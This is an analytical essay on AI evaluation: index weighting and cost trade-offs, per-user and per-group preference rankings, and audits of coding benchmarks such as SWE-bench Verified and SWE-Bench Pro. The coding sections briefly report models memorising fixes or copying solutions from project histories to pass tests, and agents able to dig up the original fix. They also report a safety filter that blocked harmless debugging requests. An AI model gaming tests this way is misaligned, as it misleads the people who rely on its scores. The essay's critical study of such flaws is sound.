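Ember's Elo score of 1,521 becomes 51.1% and Haiku's 1,574 becomes 53.7%. The divisor of 2,000 is an implicit weight, because dividing by 1,000 instead would make every Elo difference count twice as much.

The last step is a weighted average. AA-Briefcase contributes 0.15 × 51.1, or 7.7 points, to Ember's total. After weighting, all the scores listed for Ember contribute 26.6 points, so the other three tests must contribute roughly 9.4 for the total to reach 36.

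These component scores make it possible to try other weights on real models, as with the invented models A and B. Let d be Haiku's lead over Ember on a test, negative if Ember is ahead. Moving a share δ of the total weight from test j to test i changes Haiku's overall lead by

δ × (dᵢ − dⱼ)

Haiku leads Ember in coding by 34.1 to 32.7. If Terminal-Bench had the 15% weight and FrontierCode the 10%, Ember would lead by 35.4 to 33.6. The swap would shift the gap on the whole index by 0.05 × (−8.1 − 7.7), or about 0.8 points in Ember's favour. That might not break the tie, because two scores that both round to 36 can be almost a point apart.

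The weighting of AA-Omniscience can decide whether Ember or Haiku wins. Ember declines to answer 64% of the questions, which lowers its accuracy but keeps its hallucination rate at about half of Haiku's. Moving 5 percentage points of weight from non-hallucination to accuracy gives Haiku about 1.6 points, enough to win however the original scores were rounded. Moving the same weight the other way lets Ember win. A company whose staff can look up whatever the model doesn't know should probably prefer Ember here, while one that checks every answer anyway benefits more from Haiku.

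Fable 5.2 is the stronger model on tasks like these nine, and reweighting the tests will not close its 21-point lead over Muse Wonder. Moving a quarter of the total weight would erase that lead only if Fable's lead were 84 points smaller on the tests that gained weight than on the tests that lost it.

### The case for one number, and where it weakens

Averaging such different tests would make little sense if skill at one told us nothing about skill at another. But benchmark scores tend to rise and fall together. A model that is good at physics problems is usually also good at fixing software, and Epoch AI built its Capabilities Index on this regularity. It describes the score of model m on benchmark b as

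score = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b))

where σ is the same S-shaped function as in the arena equations, C_m is the model's general capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty and α_b is how sharply the benchmark separates models. Fitting all the scores together gives each model one number, even if two models never took the same test.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025) examines the same pattern using principal component analysis, which looks for the combination of benchmarks that accounts for most of the variation between models. The first component looks like general capability. The second accounts for less of the variation and separates models that are relatively strong at agent tasks from those relatively strong at mathematics and vision. It is called "Claudiness" because Claude models tend to be in the first group.

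An index is useful to a buyer who cannot predict next year's tasks. The buyer needs an estimate of how a model will do on all of them, and general capability is probably the best single predictor. An average of many tests is also less noisy than any one of them and harder to raise by tuning a model for a single benchmark.

However, a factor can explain most of the variation across all models and very little among the best. Suppose that each score is a model's general capability plus a part specific to that test, with a standard deviation of 5 points. The correlation between two tests is then

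σ_g² / (σ_g² + 5²)

where σ_g is the standard deviation of general capability among the models compared. Across a broad range of weak and strong models, σ_g might be 15, and the correlation is 0.90. Among a few leading models it might be 3, and the correlation falls to 0.26. Nothing about the tests has changed. A buyer comparing the top five is simply looking at models whose general capability hardly differs, so the specific parts decide most of the results.

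In the results for version 5, Opus 5.5 led the index but only three of its nine tests, and five other models led the rest. Full was first on GDP.pdf with 33%. Some of these wins are probably luck. Terminal-Bench 4.0, for example, has only 66 tasks, so a score of 67% has a standard error of nearly 6 points. But Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which came first on that test, scored 37% on the 1,000 questions of HLE-Diamond, against 68% for Opus 5.5. A 31-point gap on that many questions is too large to be chance. Kimi is much weaker at expert exam questions than at command-line work, and its total of 46 is not a very good measure of either.

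AutomationBench-AA matters more for Wonder because its tasks involve work across email, spreadsheets and other business software, which is close to what Meta is selling. Ember, Wonder and GPT-6 Astra score about the same on it, although their overall index scores are 36, 44 and 57. The benchmark makes up only 5% of the index.

A general factor also covers only abilities that the benchmarks test. Meta advertises a feature called Active Memory, which carries what the model knows about a user from one conversation to the next. AA-Briefcase simulates projects lasting several weeks, but the model does each task in a separate run without its own earlier work, and it cannot ask the client questions. Better memory or knowing when to ask for clarification would therefore do little to raise its score there.

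Meta plotted its own models' scores on tasks like those it had trained them for against their scores on unfamiliar tasks, at several levels of reasoning effort. Both scores rose together, as the common-factor argument predicts, but Full did better on unfamiliar tasks than the trend for Muse Spark 1.3 would suggest. Meta attributes this to a stronger base model. The evidence for that explanation is slight, because Meta compared only two models, both its own, on tasks it chose. The comparison does illustrate how models with equal scores on familiar benchmarks can differ in breadth.

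### What eight more points cost

Muse Wonder costs $6.95 per index task. Muse Ember costs $0.14, about a fiftieth as much, and scores eight points lower. Most of the saving comes from Meta's prices, which are $4 per million input tokens for Wonder and $0.10 for Ember.

| Model and reasoning setting | Index score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, max | 58 | $10.04 |
| GPT-6 Astra, max | 57 | $6.24 |
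| GPT-6.1 Sol, max | 55 | $1.27 |
| Muse Wonder, max | 44 | $6.95 |
| Muse Ember, max | 36 | $0.14 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, max | 36 | $0.41 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, low | 35 | $0.98 |

Whether extra points are worth the money depends on what a completed task is worth. If model 1 succeeds with probability p₁ at cost c₁, and a cheaper model 2 with probability p₂ at cost c₂, the dearer one pays off when the value of a success exceeds

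(c₁ − c₂) / (p₁ − p₂)

If we treat the index scores as success rates, as a rough illustration, Wonder is better value than Ember only when a success is worth more than $6.81/0.08, or about $85. But GPT-6.1 Sol is better value than Ember once a success is worth more than about $6, and it scores higher than Wonder for less than a fifth of the cost. On these figures, Wonder is never the best buy, whatever a success is worth. A company should substitute success rates from its own work before acting on this, because the index mixes success rates with scaled ratings and its tasks may be very different from the company's.

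By the same calculation, a pilot could favour a model that ranks low on the index. A firm sorting thousands of routine requests may gain only a few cents from each correct result, in which case Ember would be the sensible choice even though stronger models make fewer mistakes. If each mistake costs money, the firm should add that cost to the value of a success, which makes the stronger models more attractive.

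The trade-off between score and cost can change within weeks. On December 8 Meta replaced Ember with a version that scores 41 for $0.08 a task, according to Artificial Analysis' *Meta's Muse Ember 1.1 scores 41 on the Intelligence Index* (2026). That left Wonder three points ahead at almost 90 times the cost. On Artificial Analysis' separate index for coding agents, which runs both models in Muse Code, the new Ember leads Wonder by 46 to 44. A buyer who chose Wonder as a coding agent, assuming the more expensive model was better, would have paid more for a slightly lower score.

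### Ten million accounts

Most of the accounts Zuckerberg counted probably predate Muse Wonder. Keverenge (2026) notes in *Meta wants Muse to keep up with ChatGPT and Gemini* that the Muse agent arrived in September, the month before the model. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse Spark 1.3 as personal agent work continues* (2026) reports that when Meta released Muse Spark 1.3 on September 2, its AI chief, Alexandr Wang, said the update would help pave the way for personal agents. The agent's first users therefore presumably had a Spark model. On October 12, Meta wrote only that Wonder would "soon" power experiences in Muse, starting with subscribers.

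Zuckerberg spoke nine days after Wonder's release. If people signed up at a steady rate over the month and a half, about 8 million of the 10 million had accounts before the release. Many of the rest must have signed up without using Wonder, since it was due to reach paying subscribers first. The 10 million figure is therefore not evidence for or against the model.

Even for the Muse agent as a whole, sign-ups depend on more than quality. The number of accounts is roughly the number of people who see the product multiplied by the share who sign up, and Meta can show a new service to the billions of people who use its apps. As an invented example, suppose Meta reaches 500 million people and 2% sign up, while a smaller company reaches 20 million and 10% sign up. Meta then has 10 million accounts and its rival has 2 million, although people who saw the rival's product were five times as likely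 to sign up. A button in an app that people already open every day can easily have an effect of this size. Offering a free tier or making the agent the default would also raise sign-ups.

Sign-ups are still some evidence that people find the idea attractive, and a service with a terrible reputation would struggle to get 10 million of them in six weeks. Keverenge's publication, Android Authority, found Muse "surprisingly useful in practice". But people sign up before they have tried the agent on much real work. To judge the agent by user value, as Zuckerberg had proposed in 2025, Meta would need to know how many people came back and what the agent finished for them.

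Meta could measure what Wonder itself adds by running an A/B test of Wonder against a Spark model among Muse subscribers, with the same price and place in the app for both. It could count completed tasks, actions that users had to undo, and subscriptions still active after three months. OpenAI's experience with GPT-4o is a reason to look at completed tasks and undone actions before subscriptions.

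## One public ranking and the separate rankings of 115 of its voters

Artificial Analysis publishes how much each test counts in its index, whereas a vote-based leaderboard averages over people who may want different things from a model. In *Personalized Benchmarking*, Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026) computed a separate ranking for each of 115 active Chatbot Arena users and compared it with the ranking from everyone's votes. The average rank correlation was 0.04 with Bradley–Terry scores, and the researchers call a single global leaderboard "actively misleading" for choosing a model. The same votes gave an average correlation of 0.43 with Elo ratings. Much of the apparent disagreement is probably noise.

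### From votes to 115 rankings

The votes are old, dating from April to June 2023. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Conversation Dataset Release* (2023) describes 33,000 conversations from that period with 20 models, including GPT-4 and Claude-v1. Gârbacea and colleagues kept only the 115 of 13,383 users who had voted at least 25 times. Each of them had asked between 25 and 380 different questions, with an average of 59.

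In their Elo calculation, every model starts at 1,000 points, and each vote changes the ratings of the two models involved:

new rating = old rating + 32 × (result − expected result)

The result is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss, and the expected result depends on the gap between the two ratings. Beating an equally rated model therefore adds 16 points. The Bradley–Terry method fits all of a user's votes at once. With both methods, the researchers compared each user's ranking with the overall one only on models the user had voted on.

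| Correlation with the overall ranking | Elo | Bradley–Terry |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 115 users | 0.43 | 0.04 |
| Median | 0.44 | 0.01 |
| Range | −0.32 to 0.90 | −0.55 to 0.75 |
| Users with a statistically significant correlation | 42.6% | 9.6% |

With Bradley–Terry scores, the correlation between a user's own ranking and the public ranking was below 0.1 for 66 of the 115 users (57%). The correlation was significant for 9.6% of users, not much more than the roughly 5% expected by chance.

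Gârbacea and colleagues suggest that Bradley–Terry scores reflect individual taste better and that Elo smooths it toward the aggregate. That explanation is doubtful because the Elo calculation contains no aggregate to smooth toward. Each user's ratings start out equal and change only with that user's votes.

### How few votes weaken a correlation

Random error in either of two measurements lowers the correlation between them, an effect called attenuation. Krajcsi (2026), in *Reliability and statistical power*, gives the standard formula, which goes back to the psychologist Charles Spearman:

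observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of x × reliability of y)

Reliability here is the share of the variation in scores that comes from true differences rather than error. Suppose one voter casts 59 votes on 20 models. Each vote involves two models, so each model gets about six contests. The standard error of a rating is then roughly (400/ln 10)/√(6 × 0.25), or 142 points. If we assume that the models' true ratings for that voter have a standard deviation of 120 points, the reliability is 120²/(120² + 142²), or about 0.4.

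The overall ranking uses thousands of votes, so its reliability is close to 1. If an individual user's ranking has a reliability of 0.4, even users who shared the crowd's taste exactly would show an average correlation of only about 0.63, the square root of 0.4. Dividing the Elo result of 0.43 by 0.63 gives a true correlation of about 0.68. For a user with only 25 votes, the same calculation gives a reliability of 0.23 and a true correlation of about 0.90. The formula is only approximate for ranks, but the Elo result is compatible with differences in taste that range from moderate to very small.

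Applying the same correction to the Bradley–Terry result gives 0.07. The two estimates describe the same people using the same votes, so they cannot both be right about taste. If the true correlation is 0.68, the Bradley–Terry scores would need a reliability of about 0.004 to produce the observed 0.04, which would make them almost pure noise.

Sparse votes make these scores less stable. Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, note that the best-fitting estimate for a pair of models is infinite when one wins every comparison. A model with an 80% chance of winning each contest has a 26% chance of winning six in a row. A model with a single win would score about 1,016 points under Elo, near the middle, but an unrestricted Bradley–Terry fit would put it at the top.

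But an undefeated model is still more likely to be good than bad, so this kind of instability should not remove the whole correlation. The overall ranking is also computed from votes like these, so it would be odd if the typical active voter's taste were unrelated to it. The near-zero average probably comes more from how the fitting program handled so few votes than from voters' taste.

The researchers could measure the reliability of each user's ranking directly with a split-half test, dividing the user's votes at random into two halves, ranking the models from each half and correlating the two rankings. If the two rankings barely agree, the user's disagreement with the crowd is not evidence of unusual taste. The 95% interval that Gârbacea and colleagues report for the average Bradley–Terry correlation, −0.01 to 0.10, is not corrected for attenuation, the lowering of every user's correlation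 by unreliable rankings.

Some of the noise comes from the voters. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same pairs of answers twice, three days apart, and preferred the same answer in 68% of 75 comparisons. Ignoring ties, we would expect that rate from people who pick their usual favourite 80% of the time (0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68). The models add noise too, because they answer the same question differently each time. In *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026) found that a single answer measures a model's advantage on a given prompt with a reliability of only 0.48.

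### How much differences in taste matter

Fradkin and colleagues used 128,317 newer Arena votes, from 2024 and 2025, to estimate how much tastes vary across the whole population of voters. They did this by measuring how votes change with accuracy, length, formatting and other features of the answers, which doesn't require a ranking for each person. The average voter slightly prefers an answer with a table, but 42% of voters would prefer the same answer without one. Only 9% prefer shorter answers.

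The researchers then simulated users with these tastes and offered them ten models. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the average user's favourite, but 53% of the simulated users had a different best model. Yet giving each user their own best model would win only 55% of comparisons against giving everyone Gemini. That figure would fall to 53% if a company had to learn each user's taste from 40 votes. People can therefore disagree about which model is best and still lose little by using the common favourite.

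Even the 53% may be too high, because Arena links too few votes to the same person for Fradkin and colleagues to separate lasting differences between people from changes in one person's taste between votes.

### Topic and writing style as predictors

If users' rankings reflected only noise, nothing about the users should predict them. Gârbacea and colleagues tested this using the topics of each user's questions and the way the user wrote them. One user asked mostly about history and government, while another covered more than 20 topics. Some users wrote formal, complete sentences, and others left out articles and punctuation.

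The researchers trained neural networks to predict each user's 20 model ratings from 10 numbers for topic and 768 for writing style. They trained on 97 users and tested on the other 18. The baseline predicted each model's average rating for every user. The networks' average error was 35% lower than the baseline's for Elo ratings and 12% lower for Bradley–Terry ratings.

This is weak evidence, because there were only 18 test users and the researchers chose the networks' design based on results from those same users. The baseline was also easy to beat. When error is measured as the absolute distance from the true value, the median is a better guess than the average, so a network could improve on the baseline without learning anything about individual users.

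Topic is still a plausible predictor, since Jung and colleagues found that Arena rankings differ considerably between topics. But a programmer and a historian with identical tastes could rank the models differently because they ask for different things. That would be a difference in task distribution, which would be easier for a company to act on than a difference in taste, because it usually knows what its staff will use a model for.

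### Differences between age groups

Pooling people into groups gives each ranking many more votes. Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) did this in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* with HUMAINE, a leaderboard run by Prolific, which recruits paid research participants. They recruited 23,404 people in the United States and Britain from 22 groups defined by country, age, ethnicity and politics. Each participant chose a topic, sent the same messages to two unnamed models for at least three turns and then judged which was better. The researchers weighted the overall ranking of 28 models to match census data.

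Each group contributed between 1,848 and 2,636 comparisons, or roughly 130 to 190 per model. This lowers the standard error of a rating to about 30 points, from 142 for the single voter with 59 votes.

A model's rank in an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 places for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and second among Britons of that age, but fifth among Americans over 55 and tenth among Britons over 55. Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first overall and did best with older participants.

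Many of the lower-ranked models were too close to rank reliably, so noise must cause some of these shifts. The groups split by ethnicity and politics offer a rough check. They had similar numbers of votes but much smaller shifts, so noise is unlikely to explain all of the 2.8-place shift for age. However, participants chose their own topics, and older people may have asked about different things. To separate the effects of taste and topic, the researchers would have to give all age groups the same questions.

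Other evidence suggests that age does not affect every preference. *HumT DumT* (2025) reports that people generally prefer answers that sound less human. In PRISM, a dataset that records who gave each rating, this preference did not differ significantly by age, gender, race or familiarity with language models.

### Reweighting a benchmark to match preferences

Gemini 2.5 Pro came first in HUMAINE but 13th on the HELM benchmarks. One response to such a gap is to keep the benchmark questions and change how much each one counts. Gutierrez, Schwarz and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Model Benchmarks with Pairwise Preferences*, tested a method that learns these weights from examples. A model's score s is the weighted sum of its results on all the questions. For every pair in which people prefer model i to model j, the program calculates a penalty,

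log(1 + e^(−(sᵢ − sⱼ)))

and adjusts the weights to make the total penalty as small as possible.

In an invented example with three questions, model A answers the first two correctly and model B only the third, but users prefer B. With equal weights, A leads by 2/3 to 1/3 and the penalty is 0.87. With weights of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6, B leads by 0.6 to 0.4 and the penalty falls to 0.60. Over thousands of models, weight shifts toward the questions that preferred models tend to get right.

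Gutierrez and colleagues used 21,065 questions from five benchmarks on the Open LLM Leaderboard. They learned the weights from smaller models, with fewer than 70 billion parameters, and tested them by ranking larger models. With equal weights, the benchmark ranking had a correlation of 0.15 with the target ranking for helpfulness. The learned weights raised the correlation to 0.71 and the share of model pairs in the right order from 54% to 78%.

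However, the target rankings came from programs trained to predict people's ratings, not directly from people. These programs, called reward models, scored each AI model's answers to a sixth benchmark. With a different reward model for helpfulness, the correlation rose only from 0.04 to 0.33. Using the single most suitable task from the five benchmarks gave 0.31, so the learned weights added almost nothing in that case.

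The method also needs a lot of data. The researchers needed about 1,000 models and 5,000 questions for good results when they started with the smallest models and picked questions at random. In hindsight, 20 well-chosen models were enough, but the researchers found no way to identify those 20 in advance. A company that tries three models in a pilot could not learn thousands of weights from the results.

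### Whose preferences to match

A reweighted benchmark reflects the tastes of the people whose preferences it copies. Weights learned from the young HUMAINE participants would favour models like Magistral Medium, and weights learned from the over-55s would favour Gemini 2.5 Pro. If voters prefer flattering answers, as users who clicked thumbs-up on GPT-4o probably did, the benchmark would score those answers higher too.

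Pooling everyone's votes can also favour a model with lower average utility. Suppose 70% of users mildly prefer model A, with a utility gap of 1, and 30% strongly prefer model B, with a gap of 3. Under the Bradley–Terry equation, with these gaps as the exponents, A wins 73% of votes from the larger group and 5% from the smaller one, or 53% overall. But the average utility gap is 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2, which favours B. A leaderboard with one vote per person would put A first, and its votes would not show how strongly the minority prefers B.

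Gölz and colleagues proved that single votes cannot in general recover the ranking by average utility, however many people vote. Aiyer and Shao showed that repeated comparisons by the same person on the same task can solve the problem, but Chatbot Arena's data from January 2024 had fewer than three votes per user.

Another possibility is to protect the group that the common favourite serves worst. In *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*, Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026) divided LMArena votes into four groups by prompt language. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the strongest model on average but did much worse in some languages. To maximise the win rate in the worst-served group, they had to spread users across four models. One of these was Llama 4 Maverick, the least often chosen of the ten models in Fradkin and colleagues' simulation of English-speaking users.

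For a company, the people who matter are those who will use the model. In another invented example, 60% of younger users and 42% of older users prefer model A to model B. If 80% of a leaderboard's voters are younger, A wins 56.4% of the votes. If only 25% of the pilot's users are younger, A wins 46.5% and B is the better choice. A wins only if more than about 44% of users are younger.

If a leaderboard records voters' ages, as HUMAINE does, a company can reweight the votes to match the ages of its own staff before running a pilot. Arena's voters are anonymous and choose to take part, so the company cannot reweight their votes by age. Reweighting by age does not correct for unrecorded differences, such as how much voters know about the company's work.

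The pilot needs the right mix of people too, since volunteers may be more like leaderboard voters than like their colleagues. It should also compare few models. If one person casts 59 votes on two models, the standard error of the preferred model's share is about 6.5 percentage points, which is small enough to detect a strong personal preference. The same number of votes spread over 20 models would provide little information about any of them.

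If the pilot's users disagree mainly about style, the company may not need several models. In Fradkin and colleagues' simulations, when Gemini 2.5 Pro was told what each user liked, its answers won 68% of comparisons against its ordinary answers. The best of ten models' answers for each user won 65%. The gain from instructions depends heavily on how much users value links, and the researchers' equation gives an answer credit for a link whether or not the link works, so a pilot should check the links as well as count the votes.

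## Coding agents: passing a benchmark's tests and being accepted by maintainers

Evaluations of coding agents, models that edit and run software by themselves, can disagree even though checking code by running it leaves less to taste than judging whether an answer is pleasant to read. In March 2026, METR, an organisation that tests AI models, reported on AI-written changes that had passed the automated tests of SWE-bench Verified, long the standard coding benchmark. It found that maintainers, the people who decide what goes into an open-source project, would have turned down roughly half of them.

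### How a past software issue becomes a task

The original SWE-bench, released in 2023, draws on issues (reports of a bug or a missing feature) that developers had already resolved in 12 open-source Python projects. Each issue comes with a pull request, the set of changes that a contributor submitted and the project accepted. It contains both the fix and tests for it.

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains how the benchmark grades an agent. The agent gets the text of the issue and the project's code from before the fix, and edits the code without seeing the tests. The benchmark then runs two sets of tests. One set fails on the old code and should pass once the agent has resolved the issue. The other set passed both before and after the original fix, so a failure there means the agent broke something else. The agent succeeds only if it passes every test in both sets.

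In one task, a function in the maths library SymPy crashes when it reads the expression (2*x)/(x-1). The hidden test checks whether the function handles that expression correctly. OpenAI's reviewers considered the task fair because any correct fix would pass.

Many of the original tasks were less fair, so OpenAI and the benchmark's builders produced the Verified version in August 2024. They had 93 developers rate 1,699 tasks. Three developers rated each one, and a task was dropped if any of them reported a serious problem. That removed 68.3% of the tasks, and the final 500 came from the rest. Most of the 500 are small. The developers estimated that 196 would take less than 15 minutes and that only 45 would take more than an hour.

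### What maintainers thought of changes that passed

METR recruited four active maintainers from scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, three of the 12 projects. These three supply 95 of the 500 tasks. Five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, had each attempted all 95, and 265 of the 475 attempts had passed the tests. The maintainers reviewed 296 of the attempts, all 265 that had passed and 31 that had failed. They also reviewed 47 of the original human-written changes. The reviewers were not told who or what had written any of the changes. They accepted each change or asked for revisions, and gave the main reason.

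All 47 human changes had once been good enough for the project, yet the maintainers accepted only about 68% of them. They did rate these changes as 90% of the way to acceptable on average, so much of the disagreement was about finishing touches. METR treats 68% as the score that good human work gets from these reviewers and measures the models against it:

normalised acceptance = 100 × (% of tasks with an accepted change) / 68

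So if maintainers accept a model's changes on 34% of the tasks, its adjusted score is 50%. The test scores do not need this adjustment because the human changes pass all the tests.

After normalisation, acceptance averaged 24.2 percentage points below the test score, with a standard error of 2.7. The models passed the tests in about 56% of attempts, so their normalised acceptance was about 32%. Without normalisation, the gap would be 34.9 points.

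The 68% is uncertain because it comes from only 47 changes, and METR's error estimates don't include this uncertainty. The 95% interval runs from about 55% to 81%, which would put the gap between roughly 18 and 30 points. The maintainers may also have recognised some of the old human changes and accepted them more readily. In that case, 68% is too high and the gap is somewhat smaller than METR's figure, though it is unlikely to disappear.

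The maintainers rejected changes for three main reasons. Some changes contained bugs or did not properly resolve the issue, and some broke other code. The tests were meant to catch both kinds of fault but missed these. Other changes worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions, which SWE-bench Verified is not designed to measure. Better tests would reduce the first two kinds of disagreement, but not the third.

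Models with similar test scores can differ in code quality. GPT-5 passed the tests on 61 of the 95 tasks and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 63, but METR found GPT-5 substantially weaker on code quality. Higher test scores can also bring little gain in acceptance. Claude Opus 4 passed on 60 tasks and the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 51, but the maintainers accepted hardly more of Opus 4's work. They rejected many of its extra passing changes for quality.

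METR does not conclude that agents cannot write acceptable code. Each agent had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor usually revises a change after a maintainer comments on it. Better instructions might also have prevented many of the quality problems. However, METR asked the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which made the review more lenient than a real one.

The newest model in the study dates from September 2025, so the 24.2-point gap may not apply to the agents of late 2026. METR's evidence on whether the gap is changing is weak. Normalised acceptance rose more slowly than test scores, by 9.6 points a year (standard error 5.5). Among models that led the field when they came out, the difference was 4.1 points (standard error 12.1), so the gap could be growing, shrinking or staying the same. METR also says the gap makes it slightly less surprising that AI tools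 slowed experienced developers down in its earlier study.

### OpenAI's two audits

OpenAI had given up on SWE-bench Verified by then. The company's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, published on February 23, 2026, describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 tries. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and 59.4% of the tasks had serious flaws.

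The tests required one particular implementation in 35.5% of the audited tasks. One issue is a request to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints. Its tests import a function called `get_annotation`, but the issue doesn't mention that name, so a working solution that uses another name fails. The tests in another 18.8% of tasks checked behaviour that the issue did not mention. One SymPy issue describes a single missing solution to an equation, but its tests come from a pull request that fixed three problems.

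The 59.4% applies only to tasks that o3 often failed. It amounts to 82 tasks, or about 16% of the benchmark. If those 82 were impossible, no model could score above 84%. But a June 2026 table from R&D World (2026) lists Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 at 95.5%, so it must have passed about 60 of them.

A model can pass an unfair task by guessing what the original developers did or by remembering it. OpenAI found signs of memorization in all three models it probed, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Given only a task's ID, Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of both the issue and the fix. This kind of contamination helps a model more when tests are strict, because a model that remembers the name `get_annotation` passes a test that an equally capable model would probably fail if it had never seen the fix.

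OpenAI recommended Scale AI's SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement. It has 731 public tasks in four programming languages, and the best score on it rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited this benchmark too. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents working with a researcher judged 200 of these broken (27.4% of the benchmark), and human engineers, five to a task, judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI therefore estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken, and it withdrew its recommendation.

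OpenAI had a motive to discredit SWE-Bench Pro, since its GPT-5.5 had scored 58.6% in the same June table where Mythos 5 scored 80.3%. But The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) proposes the rule "no leaderboard without an audit trail". Operators would publish their audit results, any hidden requirements in the tests, their checks for leaked solutions, and a second score on a cleaner subset of tasks. For SWE-bench Verified, a second score without the 82 flawed tasks would have shown how much of a model's lead came from them.

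### Tests that are too strict and tests that are too lax

Most of the flaws found in OpenAI's first audit made tests too strict, so correct solutions failed. SWE-Bench Pro also has tests that are too lax, which check only part of the requested feature and let incomplete solutions pass. This was the label the engineers chose most often on 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% for the AI agents.

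The two errors can cancel out in a total score. Suppose that a model correctly solves a share p of the tasks, and that the tests fail a share a of correct solutions and pass a share b of incorrect ones. Its score is then

p(1 − a) + (1 − p)b = b + p(1 − a − b)

As an invented example, suppose the tests reject 20% of correct solutions (a) and accept 25% of incorrect ones (b). A model that correctly solves 70% of the tasks then scores 63.5%, and one that solves 50% scores 52.5%, so the 20-point difference between them shrinks to 11 points. A model that solves 56% scores about 56%, even though the tests give the wrong result for more than a fifth of its solutions.

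In this example the better model still ranks first, because the tests make the same errors with every model. If one model has memorized the original fixes, *a* is smaller for that model than for the others, and the ranking can change.

METR and OpenAI seem to disagree about how common overly strict tests are. METR's maintainers reviewed changes that had failed the tests for 27 issues, and found that the tests had rejected an acceptable change in only one. With so few issues, the true rate could be as high as 19%. The two groups also answered different questions. OpenAI's engineers judged whether a working solution could fail the tests, while METR's maintainers judged whether they would accept a particular change. A working change can fail an overly strict test and also be too untidy to accept.

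### The same model in different harnesses

*Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, from the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), measures how much the harness affects scores by comparing three OpenAI models in two harnesses. Terminus-2 gives a model only a command line, while Codex is OpenAI's own coding agent, with tools for jobs such as editing files. The last column gives the scores the models' developers reported.

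| Model | Terminus-2 | Codex | Developer's figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 50.5% | 54.7% | 57.7% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 38.3% | 50.7% | 54.4% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.4% | 52.1% | 52.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 56.7% | – | 53.4% |

GPT-5.4 nano, the smallest model, scored 14.7 points higher in Codex than in Terminus-2, while the largest scored 4.2 points higher. A buyer who looked only at the Terminus-2 results would conclude that nano scores 13 points below the full model, but in Codex the gap is less than three points. Mini and nano also swap ranks, but the differences between them are small enough to be noise.

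The choice of harness also affects which company appears to be ahead. In the Terminus-2 harness, Claude Opus 4.6 leads GPT-5.4 by about six points, but in the developers' own figures GPT-5.4 leads by about four. Using the same harness for every model allows a cleaner comparison, but the developers' figures may be closer to what a customer gets if the customer uses the same agent as the developer.

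Part of the reason may be that models work best with the tools they were trained to use. In *Continually improving our agent harness*, Heule and Katz of Cursor, a company whose code editor includes an AI agent, explain that OpenAI trains its models to edit files in one format and Anthropic trains its models in another. Either kind of model can use either format, but it makes more mistakes with the one it wasn't trained on, so Cursor gives each model the format from its training.

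A harness can also make cheating easier. An agent with unrestricted command-line access can search the project's history for the original fix or download the corrected code. CAIS hid the history and blocked access to GitHub, the site that hosts the projects, but warns that more powerful models may find other ways to cheat.

Software on the developer's side can matter just as much. Mercor's *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* (2026) gives the model a June score of 65.5% on that coding benchmark. Anthropic later re-released the model with a new cybersecurity filter, which passes blocked requests to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8, and Mercor then measured 54.8%. The filter also caught harmless debugging requests, so a company that chose Fable 5 for its June score would have got worse results than it expected under the same model name.

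Two evaluations can also rank the same models in opposite orders by chance. On DeepSWE, a benchmark of 113 tasks, OpenAI's figures put GPT-6 Astra ahead of the older GPT-5.6 Sol by 74.1% to 72.7%, according to the software company Vellum. Artificial Analysis (2026) found Sol ahead by 72% to 68%. With so few tasks, both gaps could easily be chance.

### Cursor's private benchmark and its users

Cursor has a private benchmark, CursorBench, and can compare its scores with the behaviour of a large number of developers. Jain, in *How we compare model quality in Cursor*, describes how the company builds the benchmark's tasks. When a Cursor engineer keeps code that an agent wrote, the company can trace it back to the request that produced it, which provides a realistic request and a solution that somebody used. Many tasks come from Cursor's internal code, which models are less likely to have seen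 in training.

The requests in Cursor's tests are much shorter and vaguer than the issues in public benchmarks. Anthropic's article *Working at the frontier* mentions one that consists of an error report and the word "fix". Another names the wrong part of the program as the cause, to test whether the model will question what the user says. Since vague requests have many good answers, Cursor uses AI agents to grade the answers.

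Cursor runs A/B tests to find out what helps its users. One of its main measures is the Keep Rate, the share of an agent's code that is still in the user's project after a set time. Cursor also uses a language model to judge from users' replies whether the agent's work succeeded. If a user pastes in an error message, the work probably failed, and if the user moves on to the next feature, it probably succeeded.

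Jain reports that public benchmarks sometimes rank Anthropic's small Haiku model level with or above GPT-5, although developers found the models clearly different. Cursor claims that CursorBench separates such models better and that its rankings are closer to those from live use. One would expect this because the tasks come from Cursor's own sessions, but Cursor also chose both the benchmark and the live measures, and it sells its own model, Composer.

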